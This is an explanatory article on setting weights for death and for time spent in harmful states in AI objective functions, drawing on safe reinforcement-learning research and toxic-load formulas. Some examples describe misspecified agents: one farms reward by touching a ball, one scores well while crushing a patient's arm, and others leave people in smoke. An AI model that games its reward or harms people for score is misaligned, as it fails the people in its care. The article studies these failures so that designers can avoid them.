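# Setting harm weights for death and duration of harm in AI objective functions

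## What a harm weight is

A harm weight is the number that multiplies a particular harm in an objective function, which is the number that designers build a system to maximise. A system that routes ambulances, drives a car or steers a rescue robot has to trade harms against benefits and against each other. For example, a faster route may get a patient out of danger sooner but carry a slightly higher risk of a fatal crash. If the system chooses by optimising an objective function, the weights in that function determine how it makes these trades, whether or not anyone chose the weights deliberately. The two most important weights are how much the objective falls when somebody dies and how much it falls for each minute that somebody spends in a harmful or dangerous condition.

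### Rewards, policies and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent (the system that acts) interacts with an environment. At each step the agent picks an action according to its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, and a reward function assigns a number to what follows. A penalty is a negative reward. Control engineers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which is equivalent because a cost is a reward with the opposite sign.

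An episode is one run of the task, from a starting situation to a terminal state, after which the score no longer changes. Arrival at the destination or a death can end an episode. Because chance plays a part, the same policy produces different totals on different runs. The agent therefore maximises the expected total, which is the average over all the ways an episode could go, weighted by their probabilities. This allows a small probability of death to be traded against a certain number of minutes.

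Many systems also use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces rewards more the later they arrive. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Penalties shrink in the same way, so γ is also a harm weight. At the same γ, a death 100 steps ahead, which is ten seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second, counts at about 37% of its full penalty. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. For tasks of known length, γ can be 1. The worked example below uses γ = 1.

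### The basic form

With one penalty for death and one for time, the objective looks like this:

J = E[ benefit − D · (death) − c · (minutes in an unsafe state) ]

J is the score of a policy and E stands for the expected value. "Death" equals 1 if a fatal outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. D is the penalty for death, which the objective subtracts once. The running penalty, c, comes off for every minute in an unsafe state, meaning any condition that the designer counts as harmful or dangerous while it lasts: breathing smoke, say, or lying trapped in a car. The average of something that is either 0 or 1 is just its probability, so the same objective is

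J = (expected benefit) − D × (probability of death) − c × (expected minutes in the unsafe state)

Dividing D by c gives the exchange rate, the time in the unsafe state that the objective treats as equal to one death. If D = 1,000 and c = 1 per minute, one death equals 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours 40 minutes. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 can make the weight on death seem heavier than it is. An extra 0.1% chance of death adds 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 point of harm, the same as one minute in the unsafe state. If benefits are equal, the system therefore accepts that extra 0.1% chance to spare anyone more than one minute in that state. It accepts an extra 1% chance to spare them more than ten minutes, and an extra one-in-a-million chance to spare them more than 0.06 seconds.

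Suppose a rescue robot has to carry someone out of a burning building. The stairwell route involves 12 minutes in smoke and a 1% chance of death, while a damaged corridor involves 1 minute in smoke and a 2% chance of death. If death has a weight D of 1,000 points and each minute in smoke has a weight of 1, the expected harm is 10 + 12 = 22 points for the stairwell and 20 + 1 = 21 for the corridor. The robot therefore takes the corridor, doubling the risk of death to save 11 minutes of smoke. If D is raised to 1,200, the totals become 24 and 25, and the robot takes the stairwell even though the risks and times are the same.

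The designer can also add up minutes of harm across people. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, sparing 1,001 people one minute each then outweighs preventing one death. Someone who accepts that ratio for a single person might well object to this result, though it follows from the same ratio.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) collected reward functions from published work on self-driving. One of these, from 2018, trained an agent to cross intersections where its view was partly blocked. The agent earned 1 point for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every 200-millisecond step. Before discounting, the penalty for a collision therefore equalled the penalty for 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds. The per-step penalty measured delay rather than danger, and the longest episodes stopped after 60 seconds, so delay could never subtract more than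 3 points. The reward had no separate term for injury or death, so the agent would lose 10 points for either a scraped bumper or a fatal crash.

All of this supposes that death has a price in the first place, though a designer can instead cap its probability outright.

### Scale does not matter, ratios do

Multiplying the benefit, D and c all by ten multiplies every policy's score by ten, so the best policy stays the best and the system behaves exactly as before. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives the short proof for ordinary optimal control. The underlying point is much older and comes from expected utility theory. If someone's preferences between gambles follow the usual axioms, those preferences determine the utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward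 Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends this to rewards, proving that even knowing all of an agent's preferences between gambles over whole courses of events does not determine the overall scale of its rewards.

So "D = 1,000" means nothing by itself. To compare how two systems treat death, we also need each system's c and the size of its benefit term. If a designer multiplies D and c by ten and leaves the benefit term alone, the exchange rate between death and minutes of harm stays at 1,000, but the system becomes more cautious because it will now give up ten times as much benefit to avoid either harm. With c fixed at 1 as the unit, the designer has two choices left: how many minutes of harm are as bad as a death, and how much benefit offsets one minute of harm.

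The scale does matter, however, for policies that choose at random, favouring better actions without always taking the best one. In the Boltzmann-rational policy that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the odds of choosing the better of two actions grow exponentially with the gap in their scores. The rescue robot's two routes differ by one point, so with this policy and the randomness setting at 1, it would take the corridor about 73% of the time. If every reward were multiplied by ten, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time. Scale also matters for training methods that add a bonus for randomness to the objective, because scaling up the rewards makes that bonus smaller by comparison.

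### A missing harm has weight zero

Leaving a harm out of the objective sets its weight to zero, so the system will accept any amount of that harm for the smallest gain elsewhere. With c = 0, the robot would leave a person in the smoke for an hour to lower the chance of death by one in a billion. Quoting an earlier safety paper, Knox and colleagues write that such an omission "implicitly expresses indifference". In their own, milder example, a driving objective that rewards progress but has no term for the passenger can produce harsh acceleration and jerking.

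A harsher example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compared methods that use language models to write and revise reward functions. In one simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A trained policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The same policy scored poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. The benchmark's designers had thought of the harm, but the comparison judged success by a score that did not reflect it.

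### Judgement, tuning setting or cost

The number in front of "death" can express three quite different things, and the formula looks the same in each case.

A harm weight can be a judgement of how bad the harm is. D/c is then the length of time in this state that would be as bad as dying, which is something one could ask a person to estimate. Such judgements can be very informal. The forum post *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* proposes a scoring system for the moral decisions of a future general-purpose AI, and openly describes choosing the relative weights by "feel", including the weight of people's rights against that of a human life. Other people can dispute these weights because they know what the weights are meant to represent.

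A weight can also be a tuning setting that makes learning work. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how an expert replaces the original reward function with a designed one so that the agent learns more efficiently. The reward that the agent learns from is then separate from the measure by which the designer judges the trained agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces that distinction to work from 2009 and describes reward design as a search for the reward that trains the agent to do best on the designer's measure. A penalty inside the training reward then has no moral content. If D = 50 trains a robot that kills fewer people than D = 1,000 does, D = 50 is the better setting, but it doesn't measure what a life is worth. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of when rewards can represent goals, also considers the case in which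 a designer has the goal and a separate agent learns from the reward.

The weight can also be a legal or commercial cost, such as a fine, compensation or a repair bill. Knox and colleagues tried to write "obeying the law" as a term in a driving objective and had trouble with units, because the penalties can include money, hours with police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious conversion between them. Such penalties also leave out the offence's effects on everybody else. As a possible way forward, they suggest stating the whole objective in money, as the expected change in net profit across all stakeholders, using people's willingness to pay for harms that have no market price. A company that counts only its own liability, instead of the effects on all stakeholders, gets a different D, probably a smaller one.

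### What goes wrong when the meanings mix

Suppose a team sets D = 1,000 after careful thought about how bad death is. Early in training the robot is clumsy, and almost every rescue attempt scores worse than doing nothing, so it learns to stand still. An engineer cuts D to 50. Training now works, and the robot ships with D = 50 in its planner. It will accept an extra 0.1% chance of death to avoid anything over three seconds of smoke, a trade nobody on the team believes in. The planner uses 50 as a judgement of how bad death is, but the engineer chose that value to make training work.

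Knox and colleagues discuss nearly this case. They grant that a heavy collision penalty can leave a car that is still learning stuck in place, but argue that the true reward is part of the definition of the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They propose starting with a low collision weight and raising it during training until it reaches its true value, which only works if someone has written that value down. Of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, 13 clearly mixed in rewards meant to guide learning. They studied eight of those 13 in depth, and none described which part of its reward was guidance and which part was the goal.

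There is a mathematical safeguard against some of this. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Such bonuses cannot change which policy is best if they depend only on the change in a score assigned to each situation (γ times the new situation's score, minus the old one's), because the agent then loses on leaving a situation what it gained on entering it. Designers can add bonuses of this form without changing D or c. The safeguard does not cover cutting D to 50, which is not a bonus of this form.

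Legal and commercial costs can also distort a harm weight. If a collision penalty already includes repairs, adding a separate term for repair bills counts the same damage twice. A weight set equal to a fine changes when the car crosses a border or the legislature revises the fine, even though the injury is the same.

Since that review, the practice has mostly moved towards automation. Language models now propose rewards, train agents on them and revise them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most of the resulting rewards are weighted sums, and suggests that later rounds bring diminishing returns because they mainly adjust the coefficients. An automated process may therefore now lower D from 1,000 to 50, which makes it more important to keep the designer's own measure of harm outside the loop. This also supports the warning in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell,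 Milli and colleagues, 2017) that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted, and should be interpreted in the context for which it was written. For example, a weight chosen for a simulator without pedestrians is very weak evidence of how the designer would weigh harm to pedestrians.

### Where the numbers come from

Designers get harm weights from four sources. Government agencies publish values for preventing a death, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. Survey researchers ask people how they would trade risks of death against money, illness or time. Economists and machine-learning researchers infer weights from observed choices. Many designers use trial and error, changing the weights until the trained system behaves in a way they like. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues did this.

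## How large the penalty for death must be

A designer can set the penalty D by trial and error, raising it until the system stops taking fatal risks. Several researchers have instead calculated thresholds for D above which the highest-scoring policy never gives up safety for reward. These thresholds depend on how much reward is available, how long a fatal mistake takes to kill and, where outcomes involve chance, how much the available policies differ in risk, but not on how bad a death is.

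### When a mistake is certain to be fatal

A car that has not yet hit a pedestrian may already be moving too fast to stop in time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable and work out how large a penalty keeps the best policy away from it. They assume that every action has one certain result, that each step earns a reward between r_min and r_max, and that a system in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within H steps, whatever it does. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to brake to a halt.

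In this model an unsafe state is absorbing, which means the system never leaves it, and the objective subtracts a fixed amount K at every step from then on. With a discount factor γ, these losses add up to K/(1 − γ), so they have the same effect as a single penalty D = K/(1 − γ) on entering the state.

The proof compares the most tempting fatal mistake with the least rewarding safe choice. After the mistake, the system can collect at most r_max for H steps before it starts losing K. Its discounted total is therefore at most

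[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Kγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A system that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. The safe choice has to win even in this worst case, so the first total must be smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for K gives

K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here are the thresholds for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, with times for a system that acts ten times a second:

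| Steps before failure (H) | Time | Charge per step (K) | Equivalent single penalty (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 50 seconds | 151 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 23,200 | 2.3 million |

The penalty in the first row is low, at about 11 steps of top reward, because the doomed system can collect only 10 steps of reward before it fails. D only has to cancel that gain after being discounted for arriving later.

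The threshold also changes when the designer adds a constant to the reward for every step before failure. If rewards run from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the bound for H = 10 falls from 0.11 to −0.89. The system then needs no penalty, because it already loses future reward by dying. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the bound rises to 1.11, because with a smaller penalty the system could do better by dying than by continuing to receive negative rewards. Thomas and colleagues removed a constant of this kind from their test tasks. The standard versions give a simulated robot a fixed bonus for every step it stays upright, and they removed it because it already encoded the safety goal.

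The proof needs an extension for real systems, which cannot predict exactly what their actions will do. Suppose the system has a model that predicts a set of possible next states, always including the true one, and plans for the worst of them. The guarantee then holds wherever some action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) even in that worst case. It does not cover the practical algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested, because that algorithm averages over several learned models. They chose averaging because planning for the worst case was too conservative and harmed exploration.

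The algorithm still did well at training a simulated hopper, cheetah, ant and humanoid to move forward. A safety violation meant a fall or, for the cheetah, its head touching the ground. With γ = 0.99 and predictions 10 steps ahead, the algorithm earned rewards similar to or better than those of methods that learn without a predictive model, with a fraction of the violations. Some violations still occurred because the algorithm had not yet found the best policy while it was learning.

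Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, reuse the same bound and add a learned estimate of the chance of failure, which shrinks positive rewards as the danger grows. They also turn the safety margin into a setting called aggressiveness, which fixes how far the worst safe return must exceed the best unsafe one. The closer this gap is to zero, the more the system favours performance over avoiding failures. In seven simulated robot tasks, their method had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with higher or comparable returns. But someone still has to choose the margin, so the method still depends on the designer's judgement.

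### Slow deaths need larger penalties

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar result from control theory. They start from the set of states in which a system can still avoid failure forever. Outside that set, failure follows within some time T. They subtract the penalty once, at failure, so it corresponds directly to D. In continuous time, the penalty has to exceed

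D* = (Rτ − V_min) · e^(T/τ) − Rτ

R is the highest rate of reward that a doomed system can still earn, and V_min is the lowest total reward that the best safe policy gets from any starting point in the safe set. The system's time horizon, τ, takes the place of the discount factor, and γ = 0.99 corresponds to a τ of about 100 steps.

The threshold therefore grows exponentially with the ratio of the delay between the mistake and the failure, T, to the system's horizon, τ. This growth comes from discounting, not from slow deaths being worse. When the system makes the mistake, a death T ahead counts for only e^(−T/τ) of its full penalty, so D must be e^(T/τ) times larger to compensate.

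Suppose a rescue robot acts ten times a second with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gives it a horizon of about ten seconds. It leaves someone in a room with carbon monoxide, who dies an hour later. To offset the discounting, the penalty for death, D, would have to be larger by a factor of about 10^157. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't exceed about 10^38. No practical penalty for death would deter this robot from leaving.

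One remedy, which Massiani and colleagues suggest, is to penalise the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. For the robot, that would mean applying the penalty when the exposure becomes lethal instead of at death. The other remedy is a longer horizon, which usually lowers the threshold but can also raise it.

Their example is a robot driving along a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling, and then it breaks. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and falling takes 1. Their formula gives a threshold for D of about 59 for a horizon of 0.2, 4.4 for a horizon of 1, and 5.4 for a horizon of 10. The threshold approaches 6 as discounting disappears, because falling lets the robot avoid a 5-point penalty and gain 1 point. If the shelf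 were twice as long, this limit would be 11, even though the robot and the fall would be the same.

A second example varies the reward but keeps the failures, the physics and the discount factor (0.6) the same. A satellite has to hold a certain distance from a planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If it earns 1 point for being at rest at the right distance and nothing otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns the point for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty has to reach 111, because the satellite can collect points while flying towards a crash. With a reward that punishes high speed and use of the thruster, the penalty has to reach 136. A large threshold can therefore be a sign that the reward encourages dangerous behaviour, and rewriting the reward may then be better than raising D.

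### When chance plays a part

The thresholds so far are for cases where the wrong action is certain to kill and the right one is certain not to. They are much less reliable for most real safety choices, which are between a smaller and a larger chance of death.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline how to extend their bound to outcomes that depend on chance. They pick a tolerated risk p and call an action safe if some way of continuing keeps the probability of failure below p. They then assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The algebra yields a finite, sufficient penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p, which requires q to exceed p because γ is below 1. But as they note, q cannot exceed p, because an action right at the cut-off has a failure probability of p. The extension can therefore work only if no action falls near the cut-off,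 so that the dangerous actions are clearly more dangerous than the tolerated ones. They present this as a possible extension and leave experiments for later.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, build such a gap into the theory. They look for what they call the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. Two properties of the environment bound it. The diameter, here L, is the longest expected time that a policy can take to finish. The controllability, here G, is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending in an unsafe state. If rewards range from r_min (zero or less) to r_max (zero or more), a sufficient penalty is

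D > (r_max − r_min) · L / G

Moving from a riskier policy to a safer one reduces task reward by at most (r_max − r_min) × L, where L is the maximum number of steps in a run. It also lowers the probability of death by at least G, the smallest risk difference between policies, which reduces the expected penalty by at least D × G. If D × G is larger than the greatest possible loss of reward, the safer policy always scores higher. With rewards between 0 and 1, runs of up to 100 steps and a smallest risk difference of one percentage point, D has to exceed 10,000. With a smallest difference of one in a million, it has to exceed 100 million.

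The definition of G fails when two different policies carry the same risk, such as when a robot can go round an obstacle on the left or the right equally safely. The difference in risk is then zero, and the formula divides by zero. Counting only pairs of policies whose risks differ fixes this. The argument still works, because the choice between two equally safe policies does not affect safety.

The definition must exclude policies that choose at random. A robot could take the riskier route one time in a million, or one time in a billion, so the positive difference can be arbitrarily small. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the exclusion still leaves a best policy available, because at least one best policy doesn't randomise. With continuous choices, such as speed or steering angle, differences can still be arbitrarily small without randomising, and the formula then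 gives no finite penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues have moved away from the formula. It began as an exact value for the penalty, but by 2024 they presented a lower and an upper bound instead. They also proved that estimating the true value accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the environment grows. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), their newest version, estimates neither L nor G. As the system learns, it sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state.

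This rule adds no new setting to tune, and it adjusts automatically if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten. But it omits the division by G, which protected against small differences in risk. If the difference in values settles at 100, D is also 100, and the system will accept an extra 1% chance of death for any gain of more than 1 point. Under the formula with L = 100 and G = 0.01, the gain would have to exceed 100 points for the system to accept the same risk.

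The experiments support the practical rule more than the theory. In a small "chain-walk" environment, the ROSARL team found the best policy for each of a range of penalties and recorded how often it failed and how long it took to learn. Penalties that were too small could produce unsafe behaviour, and penalties that were too large could lengthen learning. In a grid world, a robot had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and its moves could slip. With a slip probability of 0, a fairly small learned penalty was enough and the robot took a short route. At higher slip probabilities, up to 0.5, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer, safer route. It still failed more often than it did without slipping, because it started next to the lava and every route carried some risk.

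The last test used Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The rival methods limit expected harm directly. The team set that limit to zero, whereas earlier work usually allowed limits such as 25. The rivals collected high rewards but kept colliding. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures but also less reward. The proofs do not apply to Safety Gym because movement is continuous and the robot's estimates come from neural networks. The result is evidence that a sensible automatic penalty can outperform constraints that work badly, but it does not confirm the threshold.

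### The cost of overshooting

The thresholds are hard to calculate, but in the setting of Massiani and colleagues there is no theoretical reason not to simply choose an enormous D. The best safe policy never fails and so never incurs the penalty, so D = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000 lead to the same behaviour once both exceed the threshold.

A larger penalty does slow down a system that is still learning. When Thomas and colleagues fixed K at different values, larger ones led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots also learned to collect reward more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same slowdown in the chain-walk. Part of the reason is exploration, as with the clumsy rescue robot that learned to stand still. Suppose an inexperienced robot has a 5% chance of a fatal error each time it tries to cross a room, and crossing is worth 100 points. At D = 1,000, an attempt has an expected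 score of about 45 (95 from the successful crossings minus 50 for the deaths), so it is worth trying. At D = 10,000, the expected score is −405, so the robot stops trying and its 5% error rate never falls. It therefore never finds a policy that crosses safely, even if one exists and is the best policy under the same objective.

Another part of the reason is numerical. A neural network that estimates values has to represent both a penalty of a million and differences of a few points between safe actions. A 0.1% error in the estimated penalty is 1,000 points, which can outweigh everything else the system has to learn. The proofs also assume that the values of safe states do not depend on the values of doomed ones, and Massiani and colleagues point out that this fails when one network approximates both. It is not known whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. They expect the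 best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. They also cite a benchmark in which plain penalties did better on Safety Gym than a well-known method with explicit constraints, so the difficulty of tuning D is not by itself a reason to abandon penalties.

### What a threshold measures

A threshold is the penalty for death, D, at which the best policy stops trading safety for reward, not a measure of what a death is worth. In the burning building from the previous section, for example, taking the corridor instead of the stairwell saved 11 minutes of smoke but added an extra 1% chance of death. With c = 1 per minute, the robot switches to the safer stairwell when D passes 11/0.01, or 1,100, the threshold for this building.

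Now someone adds a crawl space to the robot's map, a route with 72 minutes in thin smoke and a 0.99% chance of death. Its risk of death is one in ten thousand lower than the stairwell's and it takes an hour longer, so the threshold rises to 60/0.0001, or 600,000, even though dying and breathing smoke are no worse than before. A designer who follows the rule and sets D above the new threshold gets a robot that keeps people in smoke for an extra hour to remove a risk of one in ten thousand, when many of them would presumably prefer the stairs.

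When every option carries some risk of death, a system with a penalty above the threshold minimises that risk, however much it loses on everything else in the objective. Suppose an ambulance has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on every trip, and a trip is worth 1 point. Any D above a million then keeps it in the garage, unless the objective also counts the patients who die waiting. Staying there is the best policy for the ambulance's objective, whereas the beginner that gave up crossing the room had failed to learn a better one. Massiani and colleagues think that penalising failure harms the resulting policy when uncertainty leaves no state from which a system can be sure of avoiding failure, and they suggest a limit on risk instead.

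A penalty cannot generally replace such a limit. In a small example from the same paper, a system can stay put and earn nothing, or take a fatal action that earns 1 point. The designer tolerates a failure risk of 1%, after discounting with γ = 0.1, and the best policy within that limit takes the fatal action 10% of the time. If D is below 10, the system always takes the fatal action, and if D is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, so no value of D singles out the 10% policy.

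Sometimes there is no threshold. Suppose a car can choose any speed, and its risk of a fatal crash changes smoothly with that speed. Close to the safest speed, driving slightly faster adds almost no risk but still saves some time, so the best speed is above the safest one for every finite D. Raising D only brings the two closer together. D therefore sets the trade-off between time and risk at every speed, and the designer has to decide how much time a small reduction in the chance of death is worth.

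## How time in an unsafe state is counted

The simplest running penalty adds the same amount c for every step someone spends in the unsafe state, so n steps add c × n. This total depends on how often the system acts and how strongly it discounts later steps, two settings engineers usually choose for reasons unrelated to harm. The penalty also gives the same weight to the sixtieth minute in smoke as to the first, although some injuries barely begin in the first few minutes and others do much of their damage then.

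### Steps and seconds

Suppose a rescue robot makes one decision a second. It loses 1 point for each step that someone is in smoke and 1,000 points for a death, so one death equals 1,000 seconds of smoke, or nearly 17 minutes. An engineer then upgrades the robot to ten decisions a second without changing the penalties. The robot now loses 10 points for each second of smoke, so one death equals only 100 seconds. Before the upgrade, it would accept an extra 1% chance of death to spare someone more than ten seconds of smoke, but now it accepts that risk to spare them more than one second. The 2018 driving reward in Knox and colleagues' review also depends on the step rate. Its collision penalty equalled 200 seconds of delay at five steps a second, but would equal only 50 seconds at twenty.

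The remedy is to state c per second and multiply it by the length of each step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a simulated reaching task, and also raises the discount factor, γ, to the power of the step length. Its discount factor is 0.25 per second, or about 0.95 per step when a step lasts 40 milliseconds. If a designer keeps γ at 0.99 per step while moving from one decision per second to ten, the robot's horizon shrinks from about 100 seconds to about 10. To keep the old horizon, γ has to rise to about 0.999.

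The penalty for death should not be scaled by step length, because a death happens once however long the step is. If the code multiplies the whole reward by a step length of 0.1 seconds, each second of smoke loses 1 point as intended, but D falls from 1,000 to 100. One death then equals 100 seconds of smoke again, which is the error the engineer was trying to fix.

Rescaling corrects the objective, but the system may still learn badly. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) considers an agent that acts 50 times a second instead of 10. Standard Q-learning methods, which learn a value for every action in every situation, performed worse as the steps got shorter, even though faster reactions should in principle only help. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second hardly changes the total score, so good and bad actions have almost equal values and a small error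 can reverse their order. The paper's modified algorithm was much less sensitive to step length, and the 2024 reaching experiments used newer recommendations for the same problem.

### How discounting caps the cost of time

With a discount factor, n steps in the unsafe state cost

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) = c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

As n grows, this total rises toward a limit of c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the total is about 63c after 100 steps, just under 100c after 1,000 steps, and 100c for an exposure that never ends. Increasing the time in the unsafe state from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore multiplies the total by only about 1.6.

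For a robot that acts ten times a second, with D = 1,000 and c = 1 per minute, an endless exposure carries the same penalty as ten undiscounted seconds, or a sixth of a point. The robot would leave someone in the smoke forever rather than accept an immediate extra risk of death above 1 in 6,000. Without discounting, sparing someone an hour of smoke would justify an extra risk of death of up to 6%.

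Discounting also gives the robot a reason to delay harm. An endless exposure to smoke that starts a minute from now counts for about a quarter as much as one step (a tenth of a second) of exposure now, so the robot would accept it to spare someone that one step.

The cap is correct if γ describes the chance that the interaction ends at each step, as in Murphy's interpretation, because an exposure can't outlast the interaction. But if an engineer chose γ to make learning stable, the cap is an unintended side effect, and γ has to be 1 or very close to it. For the last step of an hour to count at 95% of its full value, γ would have to be about 0.9999986 for this robot.

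### One long exposure or many short ones

Even without discounting, the designer has to decide how the penalty grows during an exposure. The table compares one 60-minute exposure with six separate 10-minute exposures, all in smoke of the same density. The variable t is the length of one exposure in minutes.

| Penalty for one exposure | One of 60 minutes | Six of 10 minutes | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
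| Linear: t | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| First 10 minutes free: t − 10 after that | 50 | 0 | One long |
| Rising faster than time: t²/10 | 360 | 60 | One long |
| Levelling off: √(10t) | 24.5 | 60 | Many short |
| Worst moment only: 10 × peak density, with density 1 | 10 | 10 | Neither |

The last row treats all six exposures as one record with a single peak. If they involve six different people and the designer adds up each person's peak, the short exposures total 60 and rank as worse.

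The shape of the penalty also determines whom a robot helps first. Suppose one person has been in smoke for 30 minutes and another for 1 minute, and the robot can spare only one of them the next minute. A linear penalty gives no reason to prefer either person. With t²/10, the next minute adds 6.1 points for the first person and 0.3 for the second, so the robot helps the first. With √(10t), it adds about 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the robot helps the second. A penalty that levels off can therefore lead a system to abandon the people who have already suffered longest.

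Unless the penalty is linear in time, the system also needs a record of the exposure so far. With t²/10, the first minute adds 0.1 points to the penalty and the sixtieth adds 11.9, and a policy that does not receive the elapsed time as an input cannot respond to the difference. For a worst-moment penalty, the record is the highest smoke density so far, and the penalty grows only when the density exceeds it, so staying longer in smoke that gets no thicker adds nothing. Some driving risk scores also keep only the worst moment, and people often neglect duration when judging painful episodes.

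The designer must also decide what resets the clock. If any break in exposure resets it, a robot with a ten-minute grace period can carry someone out of the smoke for one second every nine minutes and never incur a penalty, even though the person's lungs would not recover in that second. A better rule reduces the counted time during breaks at roughly the rate the body recovers, but this requires evidence about the particular harm.

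### Concentration and minutes

Smoke and gas vary in density, so a count of minutes alone is not enough. Regulators have to compare a short exposure to dense gas with a long exposure to thin gas. The method in HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the formula

Toxic load = C^n × t

C is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), t is the time in minutes, and n is a number specific to each substance. HSE lists the load at which almost everyone in the area suffers severe distress, many need medical attention, some have serious injuries, and highly susceptible people may die.

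For methyl isocyanate, n is 1 and the load is 750, which someone reaches after 5 minutes at 150 ppm or 30 minutes at 25 ppm. For sulphur dioxide, n is 2, and 5 minutes at 965 ppm is as harmful as 120 minutes at 197 ppm. If n were 1 for sulphur dioxide, the equivalent concentration for 120 minutes would be about 40 ppm.

The exponent n determines how heavily the formula weights peaks in concentration. Doubling the concentration multiplies the load per minute by 1.8 for allylamine (n = 0.85), by 4 for chlorine (n = 2), by 16 for hydrogen sulphide (n = 4) and by 256 for carbon dioxide (n = 8). For carbon dioxide, the peak can supply nearly all of the load, so the formula comes close to penalising only the worst moment.

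A designer could add a penalty of C^n times the step length at each step. For sulphur dioxide, an hour at 200 ppm gives a load of 2.4 million, whereas half an hour at 100 ppm followed by half an hour at 300 ppm gives 3 million. A penalty on average concentration would be the same in both cases. The calculation assumes that loads add up when the concentration changes, but the formula describes exposures at a single concentration.

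In the formula, the load is proportional to time, but the risk of death is not proportional to the load. For carbon monoxide, n is 1, and HSE gives a load of 40,125 for the level of harm described above and 57,000 for the death of half the people exposed. At 1,000 ppm, people reach these loads in 40 minutes and 57 minutes. HSE treats conditions that kill about 1% of test animals as representative of the lower level, so the risk of death rises from roughly 1% to 50% in those 17 minutes. Six people who spend ten minutes each in this gas each receive a quarter of the lower load and will probably all survive, while one person who spends an hour there will more likely than not die. Unless a separate term counts the deaths, a penalty that is linear in minutes is the same in both cases.

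The numbers are uncertain. HSE relies heavily on animal data and usually sets n to 1 when it has no data from which to estimate it. Suppose a regulator knew only that 30 minutes of sulphur dioxide at 394 ppm reaches the dangerous load. With n = 1, it would put the equivalent 5-minute concentration at 2,364 ppm, nearly two and a half times the actual figure of 965 ppm. For two hours, it would get 99 ppm instead of 197 ppm, which is too cautious. HSE acknowledges these limitations and considers the method probably the best that the available data allow. For offshore installations, HSE also provides separate criteria for the few minutes of an escape and for up to 30 minutes in a refuge or control room.

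### Minutes of low blood pressure

Surgery provides human data on the depth and duration of an unsafe state, because monitors record blood pressure throughout an operation. Researchers usually study mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Low pressure can starve the kidneys and heart of blood. A common measure is the area under a threshold, which adds up how far the pressure is below the threshold in each minute. With a threshold of 65 mmHg, ten minutes at 60 gives 50 mmHg-minutes, as does five minutes at 55. Clinicians' weights for time at unsafe glucose levels also depend on how extreme the level is.

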